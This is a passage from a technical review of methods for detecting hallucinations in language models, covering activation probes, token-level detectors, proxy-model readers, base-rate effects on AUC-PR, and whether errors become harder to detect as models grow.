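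| 70 billion | 2 | 0.962–0.979 | 0.965–0.967 | 0.967–0.969 |

Most of the improvement comes below 8 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues describe a steady rise within every model family, but their figures include exceptions. On HaluEval, for instance, Llama 3.1 scored 0.970 with 8 billion parameters and 0.965 with 70 billion.

The models in the table only read answers supplied to them, so the table doesn't show how well a probe would catch a model's own errors. In a small trial, Lee and colleagues took the mean-shift direction from ready-made answers and applied it to 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated itself. The AUROC was 0.477, no better than guessing.

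### Flagging invented names as the model writes

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so a single score for the whole answer is little help in deciding which parts to trust. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes that score every token as the model produces it. They looked for invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, because an entity has a clear beginning and end, and a probe can score it before the sentence is finished.

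The labels came from Claude 4 Sonnet, which searched the web for each entity in thousands of long answers and marked an entity as hallucinated if it found no support for it. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. In a test with planted errors, the procedure caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. Such labeling errors limit how well a probe can learn and how precisely anyone can measure its accuracy.

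Labelling every token of a false entity as wrong would also train the probe on some incorrect labels. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last digits are false. Obeso and colleagues therefore began by training on every token and gradually shifted to the highest-scoring token in each entity. They compared a linear probe alone with one trained together with adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters inside the model's layers. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B, and its first three columns of figures show the AUROC.

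| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters | Hallucinations caught by the adapter version at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| MATH (mathematical reasoning) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

If a long answer names 40 entities and 8 are invented, a probe with this accuracy would catch five or six of the invented ones and wrongly flag about three of the real ones.

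Adapters improve detection but can change what the model writes, whereas a linear probe leaves the model unchanged. With Llama 3.1 8B, penalizing such changes during training kept the output almost the same, and the AUROC stayed at 0.89.

Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop the model mid-answer. Without this intervention, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of SimpleQA questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. When the system replaced an answer with "I don't know" as soon as the probe scored any token above a threshold, a larger share of the remaining answers was correct. But reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical.

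Probes trained only on short answers, which are much cheaper to label, scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. On short answers, probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below probes trained on short ones. The method also isn't designed to detect false relations between real things. For example, an answer that credits a real scientist with a real prize that someone else won is false but contains no invented entity for the probe to detect.

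### Training a whole model to mark errors

In a mathematical solution, the error is often a faulty step rather than an invented name. To find such errors, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters as separate detectors. Each detector reads a finished solution and scores every token. It needs only the text from the model it checks. Training can change all the detector's parameters, so it is not a probe of fixed activations.

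Min and colleagues had four language models mark the faulty passages in solutions by another model, GPT-4o-mini. They combined the four sets of labels, giving more weight to the models that agreed best with GPT-5 and o3 on a small validation set. Most tokens are correct, so a detector could achieve a low loss by flagging almost nothing. To prevent this, they gave faulty tokens extra weight in training.

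Min and colleagues measured each detector's F1 score on faulty solutions, which combines its precision and recall on individual tokens. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, fine-tuning raised the smallest model's F1 from 10% to 64% and the largest model's from 49% to 65%. QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model that they prompted to find the errors, scored 55%. After fine-tuning, size mainly affected false alarms. The smallest detector flagged 5% of the tokens in correct solutions, and the largest flagged about 1%.

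The largest detector's F1 fell to 49% and 41% on two sets of programming problems, because it had trained only on mathematics. Adding programming examples to the training data raised these scores to 74% and 70%. The detector also did worse on mathematics solutions written by a different model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with an F1 of 41%, and adding that model's solutions to the training data hardly helped. The reference labels came from GPT-5 and o3 for the mathematics tests, and from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the programming tests. The scores therefore measure agreement with other models rather than with human experts.

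### Probes that learn the dataset

If most of the wrong answers in a probe's training set are about obscure chemists and most of the right ones are about capital cities, the probe can score well by detecting the topic. It can also learn a format or length that happens to be common among wrong answers. Testing it on new questions from the same dataset won't reveal the problem, because they follow the same pattern.

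Orgad and colleagues therefore trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most results were above 0.5, which seemed to support a universal signal for truth, but the probes rarely beat a detector that needs no training and uses only the lowest output score in the exact answer. The measure also counted a probe as successful if it ranked answers in exactly the wrong order. Probes transferred better between tasks that call for similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

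Lee and colleagues' cosine measurements fit this result. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. It averaged about 0.12 between mean shifts from different datasets, but 0.85 between mean shifts from two halves of TruthfulQA with different categories of question. Lee and colleagues suggest that different kinds of hallucination produce different shifts. Differences in how the datasets were written could also contribute, since both halves of TruthfulQA come from the same source.

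In *AURORA* (Zhang, Zhang and Zheng, 2026), an older probe that reads the activations of Llama 3 8B classified 99% of HaluEval answers correctly after training on that dataset, but only 56% to 57% on three others, where guessing would give 50%. Zhang and colleagues propose a detector that instead measures how one training step on an answer would change the model's parameters. After the same training, it scored 96% on HaluEval and 65% to 83% on the others. But when both were trained on SQuAD with Qwen3 8B, the older probe did better, averaging 90% over the four datasets against 85% for the new detector. Calculating a training step for each answer also takes more computation than reading activations.

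Benchmarks that supply ready-made true and false answers can make detection too easy, as Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) show in *PARALLAX*. On HaluEval, a score based only on word overlap with the reference answer had an AUROC of 0.98. That comparison is somewhat unfair to probes, because a detector in real use wouldn't have the reference answer. Their own probe provides stronger evidence, since its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model had to write its own answers.

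Probes have worked on some sets of freely written answers. On HaluBench, two types of supervised probe each averaged 0.88 across twelve models, but they were trained and tested on the same kind of question. The safest approach for a new use is therefore to label examples from that use and check that the probe beats a classifier that sees only the length or wording of the answers.

### Reading a closed model's answers with an open one

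When a provider hides a model's activations, a developer can give the model's answer to a second, open model and probe that one instead. The second model doesn't generate any text, so the only extra computation is a single pass over the question, the answer and any source document, and the model can be fairly small.

Rathmayr and colleagues tested this on RAGTruth, a collection of responses that six models, including GPT-4, wrote from supplied documents. Human annotators had marked the passages that the documents didn't support. Probes on the activations of four open models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89. Asking the same open models whether the response contained anything unsupported gave an AUROC of only 0.42 to 0.73. Rathmayr and colleagues tried just one prompt, though, and a better one might narrow the gap.

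The overall score somewhat overstates how well the probe detects hallucinations, because the six models hallucinated in 9% to 56% of their responses and a probe can raise its score by recognising which model wrote a response. When each model's responses were scored separately, the best probe averaged 0.86, and it scored 0.81 on GPT-4's. Leaving a model's responses out of training changed its score by at most about 0.02, which suggests that the probe would also work on a new model. But all six models date from 2023, so the experiment can't show how well the probe would work on current ones.

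Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that probes did no better than guessing on RAGTruth. They used only 500 responses, 400 of them for training, compared with Rathmayr and colleagues' 15,090. The two studies also differ in other ways, but a probe with thousands of weights could easily fail to find a weak signal in 400 examples.

Using a larger reader seems to help little with this task. In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) compared seven readers with 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters and found that AUROC on RAGTruth ranged only from 0.814 to 0.837. The smallest reader scored 0.825, better than four of the larger ones. Llama 3 scored slightly higher with 3 billion parameters than with 8 billion (0.824 against 0.819), but that difference could easily be chance.

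Singh and colleagues computed eighteen features, including how much the reader attends to the source document, instead of probing the raw activations. One feature, the score from Vectara's hallucination detector, is the same for every reader, so it may make the readers look more alike. That score probably doesn't explain the whole result, because attention-based features accounted for more than 88% of the importance in one of the classifiers that Singh and colleagues combined.

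Singh and colleagues also report that the method works across all six models that wrote the responses, but the labels showing which model wrote each response had been lost, and the researchers formed the six groups artificially. On a separate collection of claims and documents, the readers reached a balanced accuracy of 67% to 70%, below the 75% of MiniCheck, a model built to check claims against sources. The researchers attribute this partly to training with shortened documents.

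In both studies, the task is to judge whether a supplied document supports an answer, and a small model may be able to do that by comparing the two texts. Without a document, the model reading the answer has to rely on its own knowledge, so its size may matter more. When Obeso and colleagues had five models read one another's long answers, probes with adapters did better on larger models, regardless of which model had written the text. But the larger models also had more adapter parameters, so knowledge may not be the only reason.

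### Does the model know that it is wrong?

A high AUROC shows that the activations contain information related to error, but not that the model uses this information or has anything like a belief that its answer is false. The labels define what counts as an error, and the probe may be detecting uncertainty, an unfamiliar topic or a mismatch with a document. Proxy readers illustrate this, since their activations can reveal errors in answers they didn't give.

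Some evidence suggests that the activations do more than passively reflect whether an answer is right. Orgad and colleagues had Mistral 7B Instruct answer each question 30 times and picked the answer that the probe rated most likely to be right. On some groups of questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. The activations therefore contained information that would have improved the model's choice, but the model made little use of it when answering normally. Lee and colleagues found that removing the mean shift from Qwen2.5-7B's activations made the model more truthful on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, while strengthening it made the model less so. This suggests that the direction affects answers, at least in this model and on the dataset used to find the direction.

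Other results suggest that probes may be detecting uncertainty rather than error. Orgad and colleagues also trained probes to predict how a model's answers to a question would vary over 30 attempts. The probes identified questions that produced more than ten different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67. If the activations clearly marked an answer as false, these repeated errors should have been easier to detect. Uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, though, because Simhi and colleagues' probe-based method caught confident errors that measures of uncertainty missed.

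## Judging whether detection gets harder as models grow

Larger models that train for longer make fewer errors on the facts in their training data. Hron and colleagues ran a second experiment with the models they had trained on Google's knowledge graph and concluded that the remaining errors are harder to detect. If so, anyone relying on a detector loses part of the gain in accuracy.

### The detectors in the knowledge-graph experiment

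The team set two tasks. In the sentence task, a detector read a whole triple, including the object the language model had produced, and judged whether that object was hallucinated. In the token task, it read the activations at a single token of the object and judged whether the answer had gone wrong there. If the song is "Blue River" and the model writes "Blue Moon", "Blue" is correct and "Moon" is the first hallucinated token. The team discarded any tokens after the first error.

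They tried two kinds of detector for each task. A head detector is a new output layer on top of the language model, whose parameters stay fixed, so it works much like a linear probe. A full detector starts as a copy of the language model, and training can change all its parameters. Because full detectors don't have to keep the model's other abilities, the team expected them to show the most one could gain by teaching the model to say "I don't know" (the token task) or to criticise its finished answers (the sentence task).

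To get data for the detectors, the team had each language model generate five objects at temperature 1 for every subject-predicate pair it had trained on, then labelled the objects by looking them up in the graph. They trained the detectors on 90% of these answers, used 5% to choose settings, and tested on the remaining 5%. Each language model had its own detectors, and with more than 300 possible combinations, the team could not tune each one separately.

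Full detectors beat head detectors. Sentence detectors had higher AUC-PR, but token detectors were usually more accurate. For head detectors in the token task, middle layers often worked better than the top layer, typically by a few percent. In preliminary tests, a detector run on the prompt before the model had produced an object did worse than one run on the finished triple.

Detector accuracy rose with the size of the language model, but Hron and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because a detector that never raises a warning is 95% accurate on a model that hallucinates 5% of the time. They relied instead on AUC-PR, which was lower for models that hallucinated less and lowest for the largest, longest-trained models. They concluded that hallucinations become harder to detect as pretraining compute increases.

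### AUC-PR falls when errors become rare

The conclusion depends on the paper's incorrect claim that AUC-PR "does not depend on the proportion of hallucinations" in the test data. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC-PR of 0.50 when half the answers are hallucinated and 0.05 when 5% are.

A useful detector can lose precision as hallucinations become rarer, even if it separates right answers from wrong ones equally well. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 10% of correct answers. If 500 of 1,000 answers are false, it flags 400 false answers and 50 correct ones, so its precision is 89%. If only 50 are false, it flags 40 false answers and 95 correct ones, so its precision is 30%.

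Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, gives the general formula:

precision = TPR/(TPR + FPR/r)

TPR is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags, FPR is the share of correct answers that it flags, and r is the number of hallucinations divided by the number of correct answers. Only r depends on the base rate. AUROC depends only on TPR and FPR, so it stays the same when r changes, apart from sampling noise.

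The table applies the formula at three base rates. The last row is for a detector with FPR = TPR⁹, a convenient curve that gives an AUROC of exactly 0.90.

| Measure | 50% hallucinated | 20% hallucinated | 5% hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, catching 80% and flagging 10% of correct answers | 89% | 67% | 30% |
| Accuracy of the same detector | 85% | 88% | 89.5% |
| AUC-PR of guessing | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
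| AUC-PR of a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.70 |

As errors become rarer, accuracy rises and AUC-PR falls, even if neither detector changes. Hron and colleagues saw both trends as models grew. A falling hallucination rate could therefore have caused at least part of the decline in AUC-PR they report, but the published scores don't show how much.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove a theorem that shows where the dependence comes from. AUPRC is another name for AUC-PR. Let t be the detector's score for a randomly chosen hallucination, let FPR(t) be the share of correct answers that score above t, let F(t) be the share of all answers that do, and let π be the base rate. Then

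AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUC-PR = 1 − (1 − π) × average of FPR(t)/F(t)

For a detector that guesses, FPR(t) equals F(t), so the second formula reduces to π. McDermott and colleagues also reject the common belief that AUC-PR is the better measure whenever one class is rare. AUROC weights all ranking mistakes equally, while AUC-PR gives more weight to mistakes among the highest scores. AUC-PR may therefore suit a reviewer who has time to check only the most suspicious answers, but it can't be compared across models with different hallucination rates without adjusting for the base rate.

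The adjustment is simple. By Williams' formula, a precision of p at ratio r corresponds, at the same recall and a new ratio r′, to

p′ = 1/(1 + (r/r′)(1/p − 1))

With p = 30%, r = 1/19 and r′ = 1, this gives the 89% from the example. Williams tested the method on simulated data, and a curve rescaled from a balanced test set closely matched one measured with a tenth as many positive cases. Hron and colleagues did not make this adjustment. They acknowledge that differences in hallucination rate "had a strong effect" on their detectors, but regard AUC-PR and the precision-recall curves as a partial safeguard.

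Rare errors can also weaken a detector during training. A training set from a model that is wrong 5% of the time contains a tenth as many hallucinations as a same-sized set from a model that is wrong half the time, so the detector may learn less from it. Williams notes that, in theory, the class ratio in the training data only shifts a classifier's threshold and leaves its test curves unchanged. In practice, having fewer hallucinations to learn from could lower AUROC as well as AUC-PR, so recalculating the published results at a common base rate would not completely settle the question.

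The drop in precision affects users whatever its cause. When only 5% of a model's answers are false, about 70% of the example detector's warnings are false alarms, so each warning is less trustworthy than it would be with a more error-prone model. But the detector also misses only 10 false answers per 1,000 answers, compared with 100 when half are false, so unflagged answers are more trustworthy.

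### Why the remaining errors may be harder to catch

There is still a good argument that detection really does get harder as models grow. Guesses are often detectable because the model's probabilities are spread over many answers or its samples disagree. If more training mainly turns such guesses into correct answers, a larger share of the remaining errors will be confident errors, which are harder to detect.

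Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found this pattern in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each science or trivia question, they took the model's answer at temperature zero and 15 more at temperature 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and inconsistent otherwise. As models grew, inconsistent errors became much rarer while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so self-consistent errors made up a growing share of all errors.

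They then tested detectors on each kind of error separately, with the same number of false and correct answers in both tests, so the base rate can't explain the differences. The table gives the AUROC on trivia questions for two of the four models.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B, inconsistent | Llama 3.1 8B, self-consistent | Qwen2.5 14B, inconsistent | Qwen2.5 14B, self-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
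| Token probabilities | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| P(True) | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Probe on activations | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail here, since the team had picked these errors because they varied little between samples. The drop for probes is more informative, because a probe doesn't compare samples.

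If the correct answers stay the same, a detector's overall AUROC is the average of its AUROCs on each type of error, weighted by that type's share of the errors. As a rough estimate from these figures, if self-consistent errors rose from 20% to 50% of Llama's errors, the probe's AUROC would fall from 0.90 to 0.86 and that of semantic entropy from 0.84 to 0.72. But the correct answers would probably change too. A larger model is likely to be more confident in the answers it gets right, which would make its errors easier to detect.

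An uncertainty-based detector's performance depends on how much uncertainty differs between false and true claims, so lower uncertainty on false claims alone doesn't show that detection gets harder. Chakrabarti, for example, found such a drop in Qwen3, where semantic entropy on the first unsupported claim in a run fell from 0.365 in the 0.6-billion-parameter version to 0.255 in the 8-billion-parameter version.

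The argument also fits the knowledge-graph experiment less well than it fits ordinary models. Most of the errors that Hron and colleagues' largest model made at temperature 1 came from random sampling rather than from falsehoods it gave consistently, since it answered the same prompts correctly at temperature zero. Sampling errors can still be hard to detect when a prompt has many right answers. If an album has 12 tracks, each correct title may have a probability of only about 8%, so a low probability is weak evidence of an error.

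### Results that do not depend on the base rate

Several later studies report AUROC for models of different sizes. The researchers did not know which facts the models had seen in training, but their studies avoid the main flaw in the 2024 comparison.

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) asked seven models 500 difficult trivia questions at temperature zero. They trained linear probes on the activations just before the answer and at its first four tokens. As a simpler detector, they also tested the model's confidence in its answer, calculated from token probabilities.

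| Model | Questions answered correctly | AUROC of the best probe | AUROC of answer confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117 million) | 13% | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Pythia (160 million) | 10% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Pythia (410 million) | 21% | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Pythia (1.4 billion) | 33% | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 29% | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Pythia (6.9 billion) | 44% | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 64% | 0.67 | 0.75 |

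Roy and colleagues conclude that models below about 400 million parameters have no usable signal in their activations, while some larger models do. Their table supports this only weakly. The best probe on GPT-2 Small, the smallest model, did slightly better than the best probe on either of the two largest. The scores for small models are also imprecise, since Pythia 160M answered only about 48 questions correctly. Picking the best of several positions and layers also tends to inflate these scores.

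The trend is clearer for answer confidence, which detected errors better as the Pythia models grew. Across the four models, all trained on the same collection of text, its AUROC rose with each increase in model size, from 0.58 to 0.76, while the share of wrong answers fell from 90% to 56%. Probe scores rose up to 1.4 billion parameters and then fell.

Roy and colleagues also report that probes on some larger models work best before the answer begins. They say this result survives a correction for multiple tests, but the smallest p-value in their seven tests is 0.012, and the correction they name requires a value below 0.05/7, or about 0.007. In another experiment, they tried to correct wrong answers by shifting the activations along the direction the probe had found. They used six different strengths, and none corrected any answers in any model.

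Liu and colleagues compared detectors that need no training, so a shortage of hallucinations to learn from cannot affect the results. Their strongest method measures how far a model's final activation vector is from the point where another token would become the most likely one, averaged over all the tokens of the answer. A short distance suggests that the model was close to producing a different token. A related method measures how closely the vector lines up with the output weights of the chosen token. Perplexity, the usual baseline, is high when the tokens have low probabilities on average. The table gives the AUROC for Qwen3 models on multiple-choice commonsense questions.

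| Qwen3 parameters | Perplexity | Alignment with chosen token | Distance to other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 4 billion | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 8 billion | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 32 billion | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

Detection improved up to 8 billion parameters and then levelled off. With 1,221 questions, the small drop at 32 billion could be chance. The scores are low at every size. A wrong answer on this test is often a failure of reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about detecting forgotten facts.

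In *Grad Detect*, Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026) held the base rate fixed by labelling answers from eleven models as right or wrong and discarding enough of the larger group to make the two groups equal in size. Their detector calculates how training on a stock reply to the question, such as "Sure", would change the model's parameters. It then compares the direction of that change, layer by layer, with the average for questions the model got right or wrong.

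On trivia questions, the AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 as Qwen2.5 models grew from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, from 0.81 to 0.86 as Falcon3 models grew from 1 billion to 10 billion, and from 0.81 to 0.86 as Gemma 3 models grew from 1 billion to 12 billion. It also rose on the three other sets of questions.

However, Kamat and colleagues' detector does not take the model's answer as input. Like a probe at the end of the question, it can only predict whether the model will answer correctly. A larger model may fail mainly on recognisably obscure questions, which would make its failures easier to predict without making its false statements easier to recognise.

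Other results are weaker or mixed:

- Lee and colleagues found that probes did better on larger models, but on ready-made answers rather than the models' own.
- Gupta and colleagues report similar detection across three sizes of Phi-3, but they used AUC-PR. On one set of questions the smallest model's score was 0.69, when guessing would have scored 0.65.
- *HalluScan* (2026) found the reverse trend in one pair of models, with an average AUROC of 0.58 for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 0.50 for the 3-billion version. These averages cover several methods, some of which did worse than guessing.

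In the AUROC results, detection more often improved slightly than worsened as models grew to roughly 10 billion parameters, so the results don't support a general rule that larger models' errors are harder to detect. There is too little evidence on models above that size to say whether the trend continues, and the growing share of self-consistent errors is a reason to doubt that it will.

Most of these detectors use signals from the model that gave the answer, so a larger model changes both the errors and the signals used to detect them. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models judged answers better but also gave answers that were harder to judge. AUROC may therefore improve even as the errors become harder for any fixed detector to catch. The detector's size seems less of a concern when a separate model checks the answers against a source document, since Singh and colleagues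 found that it hardly mattered there.

### An experiment that would settle the question

The knowledge-graph models would be well suited to a decisive test, because researchers know which facts they trained on and can label every answer by lookup. The test would have five steps:

1. Train one family of models on the same triples, at several sizes and for several numbers of epochs. A large model with little training can then have the same hallucination rate as a small model with a lot, which separates the effect of size from that of the rate.
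2. Sample answers from every model to the same prompts. Analyse prompts with one right answer separately from those with several.
3. Train each detector on equal numbers of hallucinated and correct answers, with the same total for every model.
4. Use two kinds of detector: a fine-tuned copy of the model being judged, and a separate detector of the same size and design for all the models.
5. Report AUROC, and precision at a fixed recall after converting it to a common base rate, such as 20%.

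Even the most accurate model would produce enough errors to train and test a detector. The 1% sample has 6.5 million triples and at most 20 objects per prompt, so it contains at least 325,000 prompts. Five answers per prompt would give about 1.6 million answers, of which about 81,000 would be false at a 5% hallucination rate. The split that Hron and colleagues used would put about 73,000 of these errors in the training set and 4,000 in the test set.

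If AUROC fell with size for the separate detector, the larger models' errors would be harder to recognise. If it fell for that detector but not for the fine-tuned copies, the copies of larger models would also be better at catching those errors. If it stayed level for both, the decline in the 2024 results would come from the base rate or from detectors trained on too few errors.

The same data could test whether errors that are easy to detect disappear first. Researchers would divide the prompts that a small model got wrong into those that the next larger model answered correctly and those that it also got wrong. If the argument is right, the small model's detector should have given higher scores to the errors that the larger model fixed.

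## Finding where detection fails

A detector's average score can hide a kind of error that it almost never catches. Tan and colleagues isolated such errors by picking questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer 16 times. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan and colleagues (2026) used a looser definition and tried to work out how much of the detection failure comes from the definition.

### Wrong answers that a model repeats

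Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each answered questions from three datasets (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and PopQA), with three answers sampled per question. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 write one token after another. LLaDA and Dream are diffusion models, which start with masked text and fill in the tokens over many steps. A model counted as hallucinating on a question if none of its three answers contained the right one.

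The team then separated questions where at least two of the wrong answers matched from those where all three differed. Asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, LLaDA answered "baseball" three times, but he plays football. Asked who composed *The Mission*, it answered "various", James Horner and the Doors, but never Ennio Morricone, the correct answer. Disagreement among the three answers detected errors with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96 when the wrong answers differed, but only 0.34 to 0.55 when they matched.

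This gap is partly circular, because agreement defines the two groups and a detector that measures disagreement is bound to give the repeated errors low scores. Darshan and colleagues therefore kept the groups but replaced the detector with two new ones, one comparing the words in the full responses and the other comparing numerical representations of their meaning. The gap remained in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, but it shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.13–0.29 with the word comparison and 0.08–0.26 with the meaning comparison.

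Both measures still depend on how much the same three responses vary. For LLaDA, the team also drew 18 answers to each of 50 questions per dataset, formed the groups from nine of them and scored the other nine. The gap in meaning was 0.29 on TriviaQA, 0.08 on HotpotQA and 0.02 on PopQA. This doesn't completely remove the circularity, because if LLaDA gives the same answer to a question nine times, it will probably give it again in the next nine.

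A detector that uses only one answer avoids the problem. For the two diffusion models, the team trained a classifier on how a single answer took shape, including when each token became fixed and how confident the model was beforehand. Its AUROC was 0.60 to 0.79 on repeated errors and 0.64 to 0.89 on varying ones, so repeated errors were harder to detect but still detectable. The difference was statistically significant on all three datasets for LLaDA, but on only one for Dream. Qwen and Llama don't fill in text this way, so the method can't be applied to them directly. But the probes that Tan and colleagues trained on ordinary models also detected repeated errors better than chance.

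Judged by comparing the words in the answers, Dream repeated 16% to 30% of its hallucinations, depending on the dataset, and the other three models repeated 59% to 77%. When the study required each answer to entail the other, the range across all models fell to between 7% and 56%. Some of the repeated "errors" aren't false statements. For example, Llama replied three times that it could not determine which St George's Cathedral a question meant, and the study counts this as a repeated hallucination.

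The same detector can score well on one model and poorly on another because the models make different mixes of errors. On TriviaQA, disagreement had an AUROC of 0.51 on repeated errors for both LLaDA and Dream. On varying errors, it had an AUROC of 0.96 for LLaDA and 0.88 for Dream. But LLaDA repeated 77% of its errors and Dream only 30%, so the average AUROC, weighted by these shares, is 0.61 for LLaDA and 0.77 for Dream.

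### Using a second model

Comparing models is the best way to catch repeated errors, because different models tend to repeat different ones. LLaDA and Dream both failed on the same 347 questions. LLaDA repeated a wrong answer on 248 of these, and Dream did so on only 67 of those 248. For example, when asked for Dickens's last, unfinished novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong titles. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B had a self-consistent error.

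They used this difference to improve detection by taking a weighted average of two scores, one from the original probe and one from a probe on a second model that reads the same answer. On science questions that Qwen2.5 7B consistently got wrong, its own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.874 alone and 0.879 when combined with the original probe. Probes on second models with only 3 billion parameters did slightly worse alone than the original probe, but combining them with it still raised the AUROC to about 0.84.

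Other methods need no labelled examples. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes giving the answer to a second model and measuring how improbable the answer's tokens are under that model. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, instead compare texts written by a small group of models. Across five models and ten long-form tasks, they found that disagreement between models was higher on wrong answers precisely when a model's own samples agreed. Combining this disagreement with the variation among one model's samples made it easier to choose which questions the model should decline.

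A second model is less helpful for detecting a falsehood that it has also learned. Models are likely to share common misconceptions because developers train many of them on much the same web pages.

### Errors built on real associations

Some falsehoods may resemble correct recall inside the model. A model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago may use that association to name Chicago as his birthplace. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such errors are harder to detect than guesses about unfamiliar people.

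Researchers gave Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model 12,293 prompts based on facts from Wikidata. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how far its output probabilities shifted. If the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated with the subject. For Llama, detectors had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated errors, but only 0.48 to 0.69 on associated ones.

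This result is also somewhat circular. The researchers chose associated errors for relying on the subject as strongly as correct answers do, so one would expect the two to have similar activations. The researchers concede this for attention, but they found the same resemblance when they disturbed other parts of the computation.

Associated errors made up about 1% of Llama's errors on the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects and 29% on the most-viewed. A detector tested mainly on obscure people could therefore do much worse on the subjects that users ask about most. After further training by Cheang and colleagues, the model declined 82% of questions that had produced unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that had produced associated ones.

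### What theory rules out

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked whether detection has limits that no engineering could remove. Their theorems use the following definitions:

- The domain is a countable set of statements.
- A language is the set of statements that are true in one possible world. The detector has a list of candidate languages and can look up whether any statement belongs to any of them. It doesn't know which one is the true language, K.
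- G is the set of statements that the model can output. The model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K.
- The detector receives statements from K one at a time, in any order, and every statement in K eventually appears.

After each example, the detector can check a finite number of statements against G and the candidate languages. It then guesses whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds "in the limit" if, for every K, G and order of examples, all its guesses are right after some finite number of steps. The definition sets no limit on that number and doesn't require the detector to identify when it has made its last mistake.

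By the first theorem, such a detector exists if and only if an algorithm could identify K in the limit from the same examples. Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 when identification is possible. Her condition, as given in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), is that every language on the list must contain a finite set of statements that is not fully contained in any smaller language on the list that lies inside it. Few collections of languages meet this condition.

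A simple collection of possible worlds shows how detection can fail. Let the statements be the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world n, only the numbers from 1 to n are true, and in one further world every number is true. The model outputs every number. An adversary shows the detector the number 1 repeatedly until it guesses that the model hallucinates. A detector that works in every world must eventually guess this, since 1 may be the only true number. The adversary then repeats 2 until the detector makes the same guess, then 3, and so on forever. Every number appears, so every number is true and the model never hallucinates, but the detector has been wrong infinitely often.

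The example that Karbasi and colleagues give of a collection with no detector is wrong. Its languages are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on. The smallest number shown so far will eventually be the one whose multiples make up K, which identifies K, so a detector exists. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem.

The second theorem shows that detection is possible for every countable collection if the detector eventually receives every statement in the domain, each labelled true or false. The detector reports no hallucination until it receives a statement labelled false that the model can output, and it reports hallucination from then on. If the model can output a falsehood, that falsehood will eventually appear with its label.

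Karbasi and colleagues argue that the first theorem should also hold in practice, because their setting favours the detector by giving it error-free examples and unlimited computation. They also think the second theorem explains why human feedback helps. Both theorems have little bearing on practical detectors, because they concern whether a model ever outputs a falsehood. Commercial models are already known to do so, and a user wants to know whether a particular answer is false. A detector that catches 80% of hallucinations may be very useful, but it fails the theorems' definition of detection, which allows no errors after some point.

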